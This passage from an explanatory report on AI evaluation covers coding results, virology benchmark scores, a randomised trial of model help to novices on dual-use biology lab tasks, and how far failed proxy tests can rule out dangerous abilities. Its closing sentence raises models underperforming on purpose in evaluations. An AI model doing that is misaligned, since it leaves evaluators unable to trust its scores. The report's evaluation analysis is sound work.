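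METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result applies to a company that would use a model's first attempt unchanged. A company whose developers will review the code and return it for revision needs a different measurement, such as how much time they spend before the fix is acceptable.

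### Virology questions and laboratory results

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a new model. The report places Beam among the highest-scoring models on this kind of knowledge.

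A high score might suggest that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised controlled trial in which participants were chosen at random to get the help. Leading models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, and the team chose models for the trial partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The models ran without their developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests.

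The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on research that has both beneficial and harmful uses. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
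|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hurt. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample, including the largest, 68.8% against 55.3%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. The models may therefore have helped people get started and make progress without helping many more of them finish.

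Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the interval also includes a lower success rate and a much larger benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

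The trial was too small to reliably detect even large effects on the core sequence. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but both groups' actual rates were far lower. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would still have been only 73%.

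Several factors may explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to a clear benefit. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert may notice when a model's answer is wrong, while a beginner may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

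Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did not do significantly better on the one task where the researchers checked this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial mainly used models available in June 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could produce a larger effect. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the laboratory provided the equipment and materials, so success would not have meant that a participant could carry out a whole project alone.

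### Using proxy tests to rule out dangerous abilities

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so developers rely on proxies such as knowledge tests. Missing a dangerous ability is usually much worse than wrongly concluding that a model has one, because it may lead to irreversible harm to people who had no part in the decision. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous may lead the developer to delay a release or restrict useful work, but further tests can correct the mistake.

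This difference determines how sure evaluators need to be that a model lacks an ability. If missing the ability does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, extra safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has it exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A test that shows only that the ability is unlikely therefore doesn't justify leaving the safeguards out.

Whether a failed proxy test can lower the chance that a model has a dangerous ability to below 2% depends on how reliably a model with that ability would pass the test. Suppose evaluators initially put that chance at 10%, and half of all harmless models pass the test.

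| | A dangerous model passes 95% of the time | A dangerous model passes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a pass | 17% | 12% |
| Chance of danger after a failure | 1.1% | 8.2% |

A model's failure is reassuring only in the first column, because the test must measure something the dangerous ability requires and the evaluators must elicit it well. A pass is weak evidence of danger in both columns, because many harmless models also pass.

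The *Beam Model Technical Report* presents the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. It also covers a second knowledge test, on laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Beam's high virology score removes one possible argument for safety, that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model could give a malicious user enough practical help to matter.

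Results from practice can fill part of this gap, but the biology trial does not rule out substantial help. It found no significant difference on its main outcome, yet it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Its participants were also beginners, so it gives little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

Evaluators should therefore treat the gap between tests and practice differently depending on the decision. A company buying a coding agent should expect less usable code than the test score suggests. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should not subtract a similar amount from its virology score, because better prompts, tools or users could close the gap after release, as tools did for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck. A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is reassuring only if evaluators have good reason to believe it reflects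 the model's best effort.
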